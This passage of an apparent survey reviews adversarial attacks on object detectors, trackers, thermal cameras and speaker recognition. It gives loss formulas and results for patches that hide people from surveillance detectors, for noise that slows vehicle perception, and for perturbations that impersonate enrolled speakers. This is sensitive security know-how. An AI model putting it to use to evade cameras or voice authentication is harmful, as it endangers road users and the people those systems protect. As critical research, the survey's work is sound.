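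Li, Zhang and Huang (2021), in *Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection*, worked on the final detections instead. Their algorithm, Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS), goes through the training images one at a time, like the original algorithm for classifiers. For image I and the current pattern v, it looks for an extra change u that leaves the detector with no confident detections. In the simplified version that Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used, u minimises

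$$\sum_{r}P_{\text{obj}}(r\mid I+v+u)\;+\;\|v+u\|$$

The sum adds up the confidence of the most likely class for every detection r in the perturbed image. The second term keeps the noise small. The algorithm starts with u at zero, improves it by gradient descent, and uses it to update v before moving on to the next image. The original objective also raised the probability of the background class. Teli and Oh dropped that term because not every detector has such a class.

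Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, trained their noise against objectness. They used the detector's own training loss but set the correct answer to an empty list. The terms for position and class then disappear, because they apply only to real objects. Up to a constant factor, what remains is

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log(1-C_i)$$

where C_i is the objectness of candidate i and S is the number of candidates. Ten boxes with an objectness of 0.9 add 23 to this loss, while 10,000 boxes with an objectness of 0.0001 add only 1. The optimisation therefore concentrates on the boxes that still look like objects. Raising the loss instead of lowering it fills the image with false boxes. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), by the same group, describes universal versions of both attacks.

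For the erasing version, Chow and colleagues used 12,800 training images and a budget of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. SSD, in the table below, is another one-stage detector, and the number after its name is the width of its input in pixels. COCO is a dataset of everyday scenes like Pascal VOC, but with 80 object classes instead of 20. The figures are mAP on the test images:

| Detector and dataset | No attack | Universal noise | Noise made for each image |
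|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), VOC | 83.4% | 14.2% | 0.3% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.5% | 20.4% | 0.6% |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.1% | 31.8% | 5.6% |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.8% | 46.2% | 9.9% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), COCO | 54.9% | 12.7% | 0.5% |

The universal noise left the detectors with between 17% and 58% of their original mAP, whereas input-specific noise reduced YOLOv3's mAP to almost zero. SSD512 kept more of its mAP than SSD300. This may be partly because its larger input produces more candidate detections for the noise to suppress, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

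The universal attack is weaker than the input-specific attack but faster. For the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, training the perturbation took eight hours, but adding it to an image then took only 1.4 milliseconds. The input-specific attack needed 370 milliseconds per image, too slow for live video. Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because it needs no access to the detector at run time. But they computed each perturbation on the detector it was meant to attack, so the results in the table are white-box.

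### Noise computed on image classifiers

Noise trained only against image classifiers can still damage detectors, even if *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* is right that attack techniques for classifiers do not apply to detectors because a detector has to locate and label several objects at once. In *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used only ImageNet classifiers to train generators of the kind that Poursaeed and colleagues had introduced. They then tested the patterns on two detectors that had not been used in training. With a perturbation budget of 20, the best pattern lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 on COCO from 40.9% to 10.0%, and that of Faster R-CNN on VOC from 69.5% to 24.1%.

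The patterns were smaller than the photographs, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues either stretched them to fit or repeated them as tiles. Tiling did more damage in all the tests except against YOLOv3 with a generator design called a recursive U-Net, where stretching did slightly more. This may be because stretching changes the scale of the fine texture to which the classifiers responded.

These are the best results of many, and the fall on YOLOv3 ranged from 12.1 to 30.9 percentage points. The U-Net generator's results were also suspiciously uniform. Its tiled patterns lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 by 17.7 to 17.9 points regardless of the classifier or the number of image classes used in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the generator's architecture. If the generator produced much the same texture every time, much of the damage may come from strong repeated texture in general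 rather than from anything it learned about the classifiers. They report no test with random noise of the same size, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### Which objects are hardest to erase

Average scores hide differences between classes. These differences matter on the road because missing a pedestrian is worse than missing a parked lorry. Teli and Oh used their version of U-DOS to compute a separate pattern against each of five COCO categories, with Faster R-CNN as the detector and a budget of 10. They kept only images in which the detector had found at least one object of the category, so that its ordinary misses would not count as successes for the attack.

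They used two measures from Li, Zhang and Huang. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object with a confidence above 0.7. The instance-level blind degree is the average number of objects it finds per image. Despite the names, lower values on both measures mean the detector is more blind.

As the noise grew stronger, people were the hardest to erase on both measures, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. For every category except people, one pattern hid the objects in most images at a strength that Teli and Oh considered imperceptible. When they varied the length of the optimisation instead of the noise level, people were still the hardest to erase, but the order of the other categories changed. Stop signs moved from last place to second on the image-level measure, and trucks came last on both.

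Teli and Oh left the reasons for this ranking to later work. The amount of training data may be one reason, since 64,115 COCO training images contain people and only 1,734 contain stop signs. The measures may also make people look harder to erase, because photographs often show several people together but usually only one stop sign, and an image counts as seen if even one detection survives. The ranking therefore doesn't show that a lone pedestrian is harder to erase than a stop sign.

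### False objects that slow the detector down

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) presents a universal perturbation designed to delay a detector's output while preserving its detections of real objects. The perturbation creates thousands of small false boxes, which slow the detector because non-maximum suppression has to process them. This delay may cause a car to brake too late even when the detections are correct.

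The network itself does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, so only the filtering can be slowed. Non-maximum suppression works in rounds, each of which compares the strongest remaining box with all the others. If no two of n boxes overlap enough for a deletion, the first round needs n − 1 comparisons, the second n − 2, and so on:

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

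In the worst case, 80 boxes require 3,160 comparisons and 9,000 boxes require about 40.5 million. Far fewer are needed when boxes overlap. If the 9,000 boxes formed ten tight clusters of 900, each round would delete a whole cluster, and the total would be about 49,500 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues call the worst case factorial, but the number of comparisons in the procedure they describe grows with the square of the number of boxes.

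The attacker therefore wants many boxes with little overlap. The loss has three parts:

$$\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c:\,s_c<\tau}(\tau-s_c)\;+\;\lambda_2\,\overline{w\,h}\;+\;\lambda_3\,\big(1-\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}\big)$$

- The first part raises the score s of each of the |C| candidates that is still below the threshold τ. It gives no reward for raising a score further once the box has passed.
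- The second is the average area (width times height) of the boxes that pass. Smaller boxes overlap less.
- The third compares each object found in the clean image with its best match in the perturbed one, and grows when they no longer overlap.

Shapira and colleagues trained the noise on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others. They limited the length of the whole noise vector, not the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image measures 640 by 640, their lengths of 30 and 70 correspond to typical changes of about 7 and 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives results for the small version of YOLOv5. The first setting includes the third part of the loss and the second leaves it out:

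| Images | Noise | Boxes to filter | Filtering time | Real objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley driving scenes | none | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Berkeley driving scenes | length 30, objects protected | 9,000 | 13.0 ms | 77% |
| Berkeley driving scenes | length 70, objects not protected | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |
| VOC | none | 50 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| VOC | length 30, objects protected | 3,000 | 5.4 ms | 72% |
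| VOC | length 70, objects not protected | 18,200 | 32.6 ms | 3.7% |

The measured filtering time grew much more slowly than the worst-case number of comparisons, because graphics processors compare many pairs at once and some of the time is fixed overhead. From 80 to 9,000 boxes, the comparisons rose nearly 13,000-fold, but the time rose only sixfold. From 9,000 to 19,200 boxes, the comparisons rose 4.6-fold and the time rose 2.9-fold. Random noise made the filtering slightly faster.

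When the attack protected the real objects, total processing time rose by 45%. In the better-known test, on driving video and without protection, the time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, and the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second. The unprotected setting had kept only 18% of the real objects in the Berkeley images. These experiments therefore achieved either a large delay or mostly intact detections, but not both. Even with protection, the attack is easy to notice, because false boxes that don't overlap survive the filtering and appear in the output. Shapira and colleagues named removing these boxes as a goal for later work.

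Protecting real objects was easier in driving scenes than in everyday photographs. Objects on the road tend to appear in the middle of the frame, so the noise could create false boxes at the sides. Objects in VOC's everyday photographs have no such typical position, and the protected setting produced only a third as many boxes there.

The pattern computed on YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but the two models found only 10% and 5% of their original objects. The static pattern against segmentation had similarly ruined the output of a second network without imposing the chosen map. A pattern trained on all three YOLO versions slowed all three, with filtering times of 16.6 to 23.2 milliseconds.

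### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

Many newer detectors leave out the step that Phantom Sponges exploits. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to give one box per object. RT-DETR, a transformer, always makes 300 predictions and learns to match each object with one of them. Extra detections cannot slow these networks, but they can slow the software that uses their output. In a vehicle, this is often a tracker, which matches the boxes in each new frame to the objects it has been following.

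*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested universal noise on all three detectors with real driving video. The loss rewards both the number of detections and their spread, since scattered boxes start separate tracks. With T tracks and D detections, the tracker compares T × D pairs, and false tracks that persist add to the work in later frames.

The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal. At the usual budget of 8, the combined time of detector and tracker rose by 47% with YOLOv10, 18% with YOLO26 and 9% with RT-DETR, and no frame missed the deadline of 33 milliseconds. At a budget of 32, YOLOv10 and its tracker took 6.9 times as long as normal and missed the deadline on 62% of frames. With a tracker that does more matching, the slowdown reached 13.5 times and every frame was late.

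RT-DETR's 300 predictions limit how far an attacker can flood it, and in sparse scenes it was the hardest of the three detectors to overload. In dense scenes, however, it produced so many detections that its tracker slowed down the most. Capping the number of boxes passed to the tracker largely restored the speed but also discarded real detections, as Shapira and colleagues had predicted such limits would.

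False boxes can also mislead a tracker without delaying it. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) used one pattern with a budget of 8 to cover frames of simulated driving with small false boxes. The pattern lowered tracking accuracy with both YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, though generally by less than noise updated for each frame. Most of the false objects were birds for YOLOv3 and chairs for YOLOv4, which a vehicle tracker can ignore. Wu, Chan and colleagues suggest targeting a particular class, as Shapira and colleagues had done with cars.

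Most of the other work on transformer detectors uses input-specific noise. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) introduced a white-box attack that uses the intermediate losses of DETR, RT-DETR's predecessor. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) made twelve large models fail on COCO by concentrating the noise on vulnerable regions. The transformer design evidently does not protect a detector when the attacker can optimise the noise for each image. The universal results for RT-DETR are about creating false objects, so they do not show how well one fixed pattern could erase real ones.

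### Detectors that combine several frames

Some detectors also use earlier frames, which helps them find objects that are briefly hidden. Earlier frames might also help against noise if they contain evidence that the attacker failed to remove. Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, tested this on a convolutional detector that takes four frames half a second apart and predicts the boxes for the last one. Each frame first passes through its own set of layers, and later layers merge the results.

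Their first attempt at an erasing attack maximised the training loss with respect to the true boxes, but the noise produced false detections instead of hiding the existing objects. Like Chow and colleagues, they then minimised the loss with an empty list of boxes as the target, which erased the objects. They also computed a universal patch that covered about 1% of the image. Its effect varied by only a few percentage points across 33 positions.

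The table gives the average precision for cars on two driving datasets. The defended models had trained on noise with a budget of 5 or on patches, computed separately for each input sequence. Pavlitskaya and colleagues then computed new universal attacks against every model:

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Noise, budget 5 | Noise, budget 10 | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | ordinary | 74.8% | 34.7% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
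| KITTI | on noise | 62.8% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 42.8% |
| KITTI | on patches | 66.5% | 24.5% | 23.1% | 52.2% |
| nuScenes | ordinary | 73.2% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| nuScenes | on noise | 72.2% | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.5% |
| nuScenes | on patches | 74.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 61.9% |

Four frames of input gave the undefended detector almost no protection at a budget of 10. Attacks on only some of the frames were weaker. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimised noise for the oldest frame and added it only there, average precision on KITTI stayed at 58.5%. Later frames mattered more, but noise on the current frame alone was much weaker than noise that also covered the frames just before it. The earlier frames therefore provide some independent evidence, but universal noise added to a camera's whole output reaches all of them.

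Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that a longer frame history makes the detector more robust, but the figures they give for this are from clean images. Average precision on nuScenes was 52.2% with two frames, 63.1% with three and 73.2% with four. They don't give matching figures under attack, so the evidence for greater robustness is weak.

Adversarial training helped more than the extra frames, but mainly against the kind of attack used in training. On nuScenes, the model trained on noise kept 68.2% under noise at a budget of 10 but only 3.5% under a patch. It may also be less resistant to noise than it appears. On KITTI, doubling the budget from 5 to 10 did not lower its score at all, even though the larger budget allows every pattern the smaller one does and more, so the search probably missed stronger patterns. In one example, noise optimised for a single sequence made the defended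 model lose every detection.

### One low-rank pattern for a whole video

Noise that changes from frame to frame can flicker, and noise concentrated on a few pixels tends to trail visibly behind moving objects. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, instead looked for a single pattern with a simple structure that would blend into the background of a surveillance video. They attacked Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object, and had full access to the model. For the B frames of a clip, the pattern minimises

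$$-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}L\big(f(x_b+\delta),f(x_b)\big)+\sum_{c}\Big(\lambda_1\|\delta^c\|_*+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\delta^c\|_F^2\Big)$$

L grows as the detector's output moves away from its output on the clean frame. The second sum runs over the three colour channels. Its last term, the sum of the squared pixel changes, limits the perturbation's overall strength, and the nuclear norm ‖δ‖\* controls its structure.

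Any grid of numbers is a sum of simple layers, each the product of one brightness profile down the image and one across it, like the stripes in a plaid cloth. The singular values are the weights of these layers, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Two small patterns show what it penalises:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

A and B both change every pixel by 3, so neither a budget nor the squared term would distinguish them. A is a single layer with singular values of 6 and 0, which gives a nuclear norm of 6. B needs two layers with singular values of about 4.24 each, which gives a nuclear norm of 8.49. The penalty therefore favours A. In a large image, it pushes most singular values towards zero and leaves a few broad layers, called a low-rank pattern.

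Jacob and colleagues compared their method with earlier low-rank attacks on three sets of surveillance footage. They divided the number of boxes reported over a whole clip with the noise by the number without it. On the seven pedestrian scenes of PETS 2009, their pattern left 6% as many boxes, while the best earlier method left 63%. On 15 clips of a road junction in Michigan, the figures were 19% and 34%. False boxes can offset erased ones in this ratio, but at 6% there can be few false boxes. A version that used only the strongest layer in each channel had less than half the nuclear norm on these two datasets and left 45% and 42% of the boxes.

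"Universal" has a narrower meaning here than in the other attacks. The optimisation averages over the frames of one clip, so the same pattern works throughout that clip, but a new video needs a new optimisation. Jacob and colleagues report no test of a pattern on a different video. In the terms used for photographs, the attack is input-specific, with a whole video as the input. It also assumes a fixed camera, since a pattern fitted to the background becomes misaligned when the camera moves.

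## 2019 to 2026: printed patterns that hide people from detectors

An attacker who adds noise to a whole frame needs access to the picture after the camera has taken it. Someone walking past a camera controls only their own appearance, which is a small, moving part of the picture. Researchers who wanted attacks to work outside the computer therefore replaced faint noise with patches that a person can hold or wear. There is no limit on how much a patch can change each pixel it covers, so it can use any printable colour. But the same patch has to work on different bodies, against any background, and at distances where the camera records it with few pixels. It also has to be conspicuous because, as Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, the camera must be able to pick up the change.

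In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made an early patch of this kind, a printed piece of cardboard that hid the person holding it from YOLOv2. They did not measure how often it worked or try it on other detectors. Wu, Lim and colleagues did both in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019).

### How an attacker computes the patch

The attacker starts with photographs of people. At each step, a program pastes the patch over every person, scaled to fit, and runs the detector. It then changes the patch to lower the objectness scores, as full-frame attacks also do. In general terms, the patch P minimises

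$$\mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\big[S(R_\theta(I,P))\big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{NPS}(P)+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

Here R_θ(I, P) is photograph I with the patch P pasted in after a random distortion θ, and S measures how strongly the detector still responds to the people. Many attacks use the highest score on each person, because if it falls below the threshold, all the others do too. The non-printability score (NPS) grows as the patch's colours move away from those a printer can produce. Total variation (TV) grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth patches.

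Wu and colleagues left out the printability term and penalised every candidate box instead of only the strongest:

$$S=\sum_i \max(s_i+1,\,0)^2$$

On their scale, a positive score s means that the box contains a person. A score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a score of 0 adds 1, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing.

The distortions changed the brightness, contrast, angle and position of the patch. One version also warped it to imitate creased cloth.

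### Digital results, and how much a plain grey patch achieves

Wu and colleagues trained their patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people. They attacked YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, one of which proposes regions from features at a single scale and the other from several scales. The table gives the average precision for people:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, one scale | Faster R-CNN, several scales | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
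|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 82.2% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Plain grey | 45.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 65.6% |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN, several scales | 20.9% | 23.5% | 22.6% | 40.2% |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 21.1% | 21.5% | 10.7% | 18.1% |
| Computed on YOLOv3 | 28.3% | 31.5% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Computed on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN | 20.0% | 23.2% | 17.5% | 39.0% |
| Computed on all three | 21.1% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 29.8% |

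Covering the torso with a grey rectangle substantially lowers detection performance. On both versions of Faster R-CNN, this accounts for more than half of the drop caused by the YOLOv2 patch. On the YOLO detectors, it accounts for 25% to 30%, so most of the patch's effect there comes from its adversarial pattern.

The patch trained on YOLOv2 alone did about as well on Faster R-CNN as the ensemble patches, which were trained on several detectors to improve transfer, and it did better than they did on YOLOv3. YOLO patches worked well on Faster R-CNN, but Faster R-CNN patches were much weaker against YOLOv3. The patches also lowered the scores of six other detectors with different designs, and they still worked on two other sets of photographs, where the ensemble patches did best.

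Patches trained to hide people also hid other things. On Pascal VOC, the person patch lowered the average precision for buses from 82.9% to 13.5%, while a patch trained on buses lowered it to 18.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because people appear in photographs with most other classes. Not every patch beat the plain grey control. The patch trained on horses left their average precision at 27.9%, compared with 22.7% for the control.

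### From the screen to paper and cloth

For the first physical test, Wu and colleagues printed ten patches as posters and took 630 photographs, some without a poster, at 15 locations. The optimised posters hid people better than the control posters, and the YOLOv2 patch was again the strongest. The same patch did poorly when held upside down, which is good evidence that the detector responded to the specific pattern and not just to bright colours or a covered torso. All the patches worked less well in print than digitally. The posters only slightly affected the multi-scale version of Faster R-CNN, which had lost most of its average precision in the digital test.

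Clothing was the harder test. Wu and colleagues photographed a person in printed tops at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern made YOLOv2 miss the wearer completely about half the time. The pattern transferred poorly to other detectors. In digital images, the same patch had cut YOLOv2's average precision by 83%. The two figures can't be compared directly, because average precision also falls when a detector splits a person into several partial boxes, which often happened with the clothes. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs complete misses, so the rate of complete misses matters more.

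To find out why printing weakens the attack, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls", printed photographs of people on which they laid small paper patches. The prints were accurate and involved no cloth or real bodies, but the patches worked only slightly better than on full-size posters. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and automatic image processing. The test used only 20 photographs and one detector, but the finding would explain why simulating creased cloth during training did not help. Patches trained that way did worse both digitally and on shirts, perhaps because the extra distortion made the optimisation harder.

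### One pattern for every member of a category

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, looked for one design that worked on every object in a category, such as people or cars. They attacked Faster R-CNN in two stages. The first reduced the number of good region proposals, and the second also disturbed the labels and positions of the remaining boxes. The design had to stay close to a natural picture, such as a photograph of a dog, so that it could pass as decoration. They placed the design on three, seven or eight areas of a person's clothes and accessories.

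Two photographs of a real street never have quite the same light and camera position, which makes it hard to compare attacks fairly. Huang and colleagues therefore built 20 virtual indoor and outdoor scenes, each with 18 cameras and three levels of brightness. They measured how often the detector still labelled the figure as a person:

| Pose | No pattern | Natural pictures | Three areas | Eight areas |
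|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 98% | 96% | 39% | 7% |
| Walking | 95% | 93% | 26% | 4% |
| Sitting | 98% | 95% | 70% | 46% |

Ordinary pictures in the same places had almost no effect, so covering the clothes did not cause the damage. Sitting figures were harder to hide because their pose concealed part of the pattern. Without simulated cloth stretching, the rate for standing figures with eight areas rose from 7% to 66%. This contrasts with what Wu and colleagues found, though the two groups simulated the distortion differently.

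The patterns also worked on real volunteers. In 3,693 video frames of people walking towards the camera and changing posture, the detector labelled them correctly in 15% to 34% of frames, depending on the scene. The attack was weaker at long distances and steep angles. It also transferred unevenly between networks. With one pattern, the network it was computed on still recognised 4% of walking figures, while YOLOv3 recognised 69%.

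The measure overstates how well the attack hides people. A box labelled "dog" around a person counts as a success, but the detector has still found something there, and an operator watching the screen would see the box.

### Clothes that work from more angles

A camera can't see a patch on the chest once the wearer turns around. In 2022, Hu and colleagues addressed this with AdvTexture, a pattern that repeats without seams and still works when cut at any point. It can cover a whole garment, so part of the pattern is visible from every side.

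Hands, bags and folds can still cover part of a pattern. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *DePatch* that losing a small part of an earlier patch weakened it disproportionately. They attributed this to optimising all parts of the patch together, which makes each part depend on the others. They therefore divided the patch into blocks and made a random selection of them transparent at each training step, so that the remaining blocks had to work without them.

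They retested earlier patterns as posters on three volunteers, with YOLOv2 as the detector. These are the shares of frames in which the attack succeeded:

| Pattern | 1.5 m | 3 m | 4.5 m | Both hands in front | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues (2019) | 12% | 59% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues (2020) | 22% | 67% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
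| AdvTexture (2022) | 56% | 81% | 17% | 29% | 36% |
| DePatch (2024) | 70% | 90% | 83% | 81% | 57% |

Digital results can be misleading. The cardboard patch cut average precision from nearly 100% to 18.6% on digital photographs, but as a poster it never worked at 4.5 metres. Clothes did better than posters. AdvTexture succeeded in 81% of frames and DePatch in 96% when the wearer was seen from all sides.

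These figures probably overstate DePatch's effectiveness somewhat, since its inventors ran the test and also counted a frame as a success if the detector put the box in the wrong place. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their pattern sometimes caused such misplaced boxes. YOLOv2 was also an old detector by 2024. In digital tests with simulated distortions, YOLOv5's average precision was 90.7% against the AdvTexture pattern computed on YOLOv2 and 60.4% against DePatch.

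### Patterns for heat cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces radiate, so printed colours don't affect the image. Earlier attacks used small light bulbs or insulating clothing. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarse grid of two materials with different emissivity, which is how strongly a surface radiates at a given temperature, so each cell appears either dark or bright. Its loss makes the detector's internal features for the person resemble those for the background, rather than only lowering the detector's confidence.

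On test images, the pattern hid people from YOLOv5 81.2% of the time, but from YOLOv8 only 24.0% of the time. Real tests used a general pattern and two designed for particular surroundings:

| Pattern | Indoors | Countryside | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94.5% | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| For the countryside | 93.3% | 91.2% | 31.0% |
| For the city | 93.7% | 68.6% | 80.4% |

The general pattern works across different people but much less well across different backgrounds. Chen and colleagues therefore built a panel of 24 cells that can switch electrically from one pattern to another. Even when its pattern matched the surroundings, the panel succeeded less often than the fixed materials, with success rates of 82.4% in the countryside and 56.3% in the city. The wearer also has to choose a pattern for each place, so the panel is no longer one fixed perturbation.

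### What happens when all patches face the same test

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 13 published attacks on person detectors against 48 detectors in a driving simulator, using the same weather, light, distances and camera angles for every attack. They measured success as the share of normal recall that the detector lost, so a fall from 90% to 81% would count as 10%.

Most attacks scored below 20%. Some scored below zero, meaning the detector found people more often when they wore the pattern, perhaps because it made them stand out. AdvTexture did best, and it also beat the other early patterns in the test by Cheng and colleagues.

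Lian and colleagues say their figures are so much lower than the original ones because they used newer detectors than the patterns were made for and included rain, fog, darkness and long distances. When they removed these difficult conditions in a check with YOLOv7, the attacks they retested became noticeably more effective. The benchmark therefore shows that an attacker can expect little from a ready-made pattern, but it does not show how well a pattern computed for a current detector would work.

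Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, computed patches for newer detectors. In digital images, a patch trained on YOLOv9 reduced that detector's score to 7.0% of the clean result, so newer detectors are still vulnerable to an attacker who has their weights. The printed patches were tested only at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film. In the same digital comparison, the camouflage of Huang and colleagues was the weakest of six attacks on every detector, although it had easily beaten the cardboard patch in Huang and colleagues' own virtual scenes. The two comparisons used different images and measures, but the reversal is a good reason not to rely on rankings from papers that propose one of the ranked attacks.

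Printed patches still work less well at a distance. In phone footage of one patch, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that the detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. The effect of light is less clear, because this patch became weaker in brighter light, whereas Huang and colleagues had found the opposite.

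A patch's success also depends on the viewing angle, which simple tests can conceal. Researchers often paste a flat patch into a photograph and distort it, which can keep it readable from angles where a real one would be foreshortened. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) instead reconstructed real places in three dimensions and moved a virtual camera through them. Its results matched real photographs of the patches 99.3% of the time, compared with 93.5% for pasted patches. Pasting greatly overestimated success at close, slanting views. Across patches for various objects, an attack that worked from one viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. Training with realistic changes of viewpoint widened that range, while the printability and smoothness terms mostly affected how the patch looked and printed.

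### Whether a conspicuous pattern can be a stealthy attack

Wei and colleagues treat stealth, effectiveness and robustness as three requirements that attackers have to trade off. A sweatshirt covered in garish shapes is easy to notice, and someone who notices it can stop the attack before it succeeds.

However, operators often install detectors so that nobody has to watch the cameras. If a guard looks at the screen only after an alarm, a person who triggers no alarm can wear almost anything. Passers-by may see the pattern, but they have no reason to think it is an attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) adds that papers, phones and posters blend into everyday surroundings. This argument is convincing for unattended cameras but much weaker where guards are present or someone reviews the recording after a theft, since a distinctive sweatshirt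 would then help identify the wearer.

The trade-off between looking natural and fooling detectors has also weakened. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, an earlier natural-looking patch was weaker than the cardboard patch on all eight detectors. *BadPatch* (2024), which uses an image generator to make natural-looking patches, reports a success rate of 79.1% on one set of digital photographs, compared with 56.8% for an unnatural patch called T-SEA. Yan and colleagues still acknowledge that their own patch does not look natural.

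Software can also look for patches. In the 2025 comparison of defences, LGS and NAPGuard effectively removed the printed patch before it could mislead the detector. A third program, PAD, tended to mistake people for patches, which also caused detection errors.

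## 2020 to 2026: universal noise against speaker recognition

Speaker recognition systems identify people by their voices, for example to verify a bank customer over the phone or to let a voice assistant respond only to its owner. An attacker may want to pass as someone else or avoid being recognised. A universal perturbation can achieve either goal more easily than it can make a speech recognition system output a chosen transcript.

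### Three recognition tasks

*DUAP* distinguishes three tasks. In each, the system compares a new recording's embedding with those of its enrolled users.

- Verification checks one claimed identity, using a similarity threshold.
- Closed-set identification names the enrolled speaker with the highest similarity. It always names someone.
- Open-set identification does the same but rejects the recording as unknown if even the best match is too weak.

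The same noise can succeed at one task and fail at another. Suppose a match requires a similarity of at least 0.5, and a clean recording of Anna has a similarity of 0.8 to her stored voice and 0.3 to Ben's. Noise changes these to 0.35 and 0.4. A closed-set system now names Ben, an open-set system reports an unknown speaker, and a verification system rejects the claim that the speaker is Ben. If the attacker only wanted to hide Anna, the noise succeeds against all three systems.

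Some verification systems also require a fixed passphrase, but this doesn't necessarily stop a universal attack. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one that let an attacker pass with an arbitrary wrong phrase and without a recording of the victim's enrolment.

### Why averaging helps the attacker

Several of these attacks target X-vector, a widely used speaker model. It cuts the recording into short frames, and a network computes features for each frame. A pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the whole recording, and the last layers turn these statistics into the embedding.

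The pooling step discards the order of the frames. If noise covers a share q of the frames and shifts a feature by d in each, the feature's mean shifts by q × d. A half-second sound in a 1.75-second recording covers about 29% of the frames, so it has to shift the feature by 3.5 in those frames to shift the mean by 1. The attacker can therefore make up for a short sound by making its effect stronger. This doesn't work against a CTC speech recogniser, which returns an empty transcript only if it outputs a blank in every frame.

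Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *AdvPulse* with a 0.16-second sound computed for one recording. X-vector misidentified the speaker when they placed this sound over speech, and also when they placed a second sound in a pause between words. The sound therefore doesn't have to mask the voice.

### Two attacks from 2020

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition*, trained a generator against SincNet, a model that works directly on the sound wave. The generator turns 100 random numbers into 0.2 seconds of noise, which the attacker repeats and trims to the length of the recording. The loss falls as the highest-scoring wrong speaker's score rises relative to the correct speaker's, up to a cap, and increases with the size of the noise.

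They tested it on two collections of speech. PESQ is an automatic estimate of sound quality that compares the perturbed recording with the original on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5:

| Dataset | Speakers | Goal | Success | SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 462 | any wrong speaker | 97.0% | 49.9 dB | 3.00 |
| TIMIT | 462 | a chosen speaker | 97.2% | 48.5 dB | 2.48 |
| LibriSpeech | 2,484 | any wrong speaker | 96.3% | 31.2 dB | 2.33 |
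| LibriSpeech | 2,484 | a chosen speaker | 64.1% | 29.9 dB | 2.11 |

Without an attack, SincNet named the wrong speaker for at most 1.5% of recordings. The targeted results are the stronger evidence, because random noise would hardly ever make SincNet name one chosen speaker out of hundreds. On LibriSpeech, the success rate ranged from 40.8% to 95.5% across the five targets. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower average on LibriSpeech to its larger number of speakers, but with so few targets, the choice of speaker may matter as much.

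The paper describes the noise as noticeable, which is surprising at an SNR of almost 50 dB. Its printed formula compares the norms of the two signals rather than their powers, so its decibel values may not be comparable with those in other papers.

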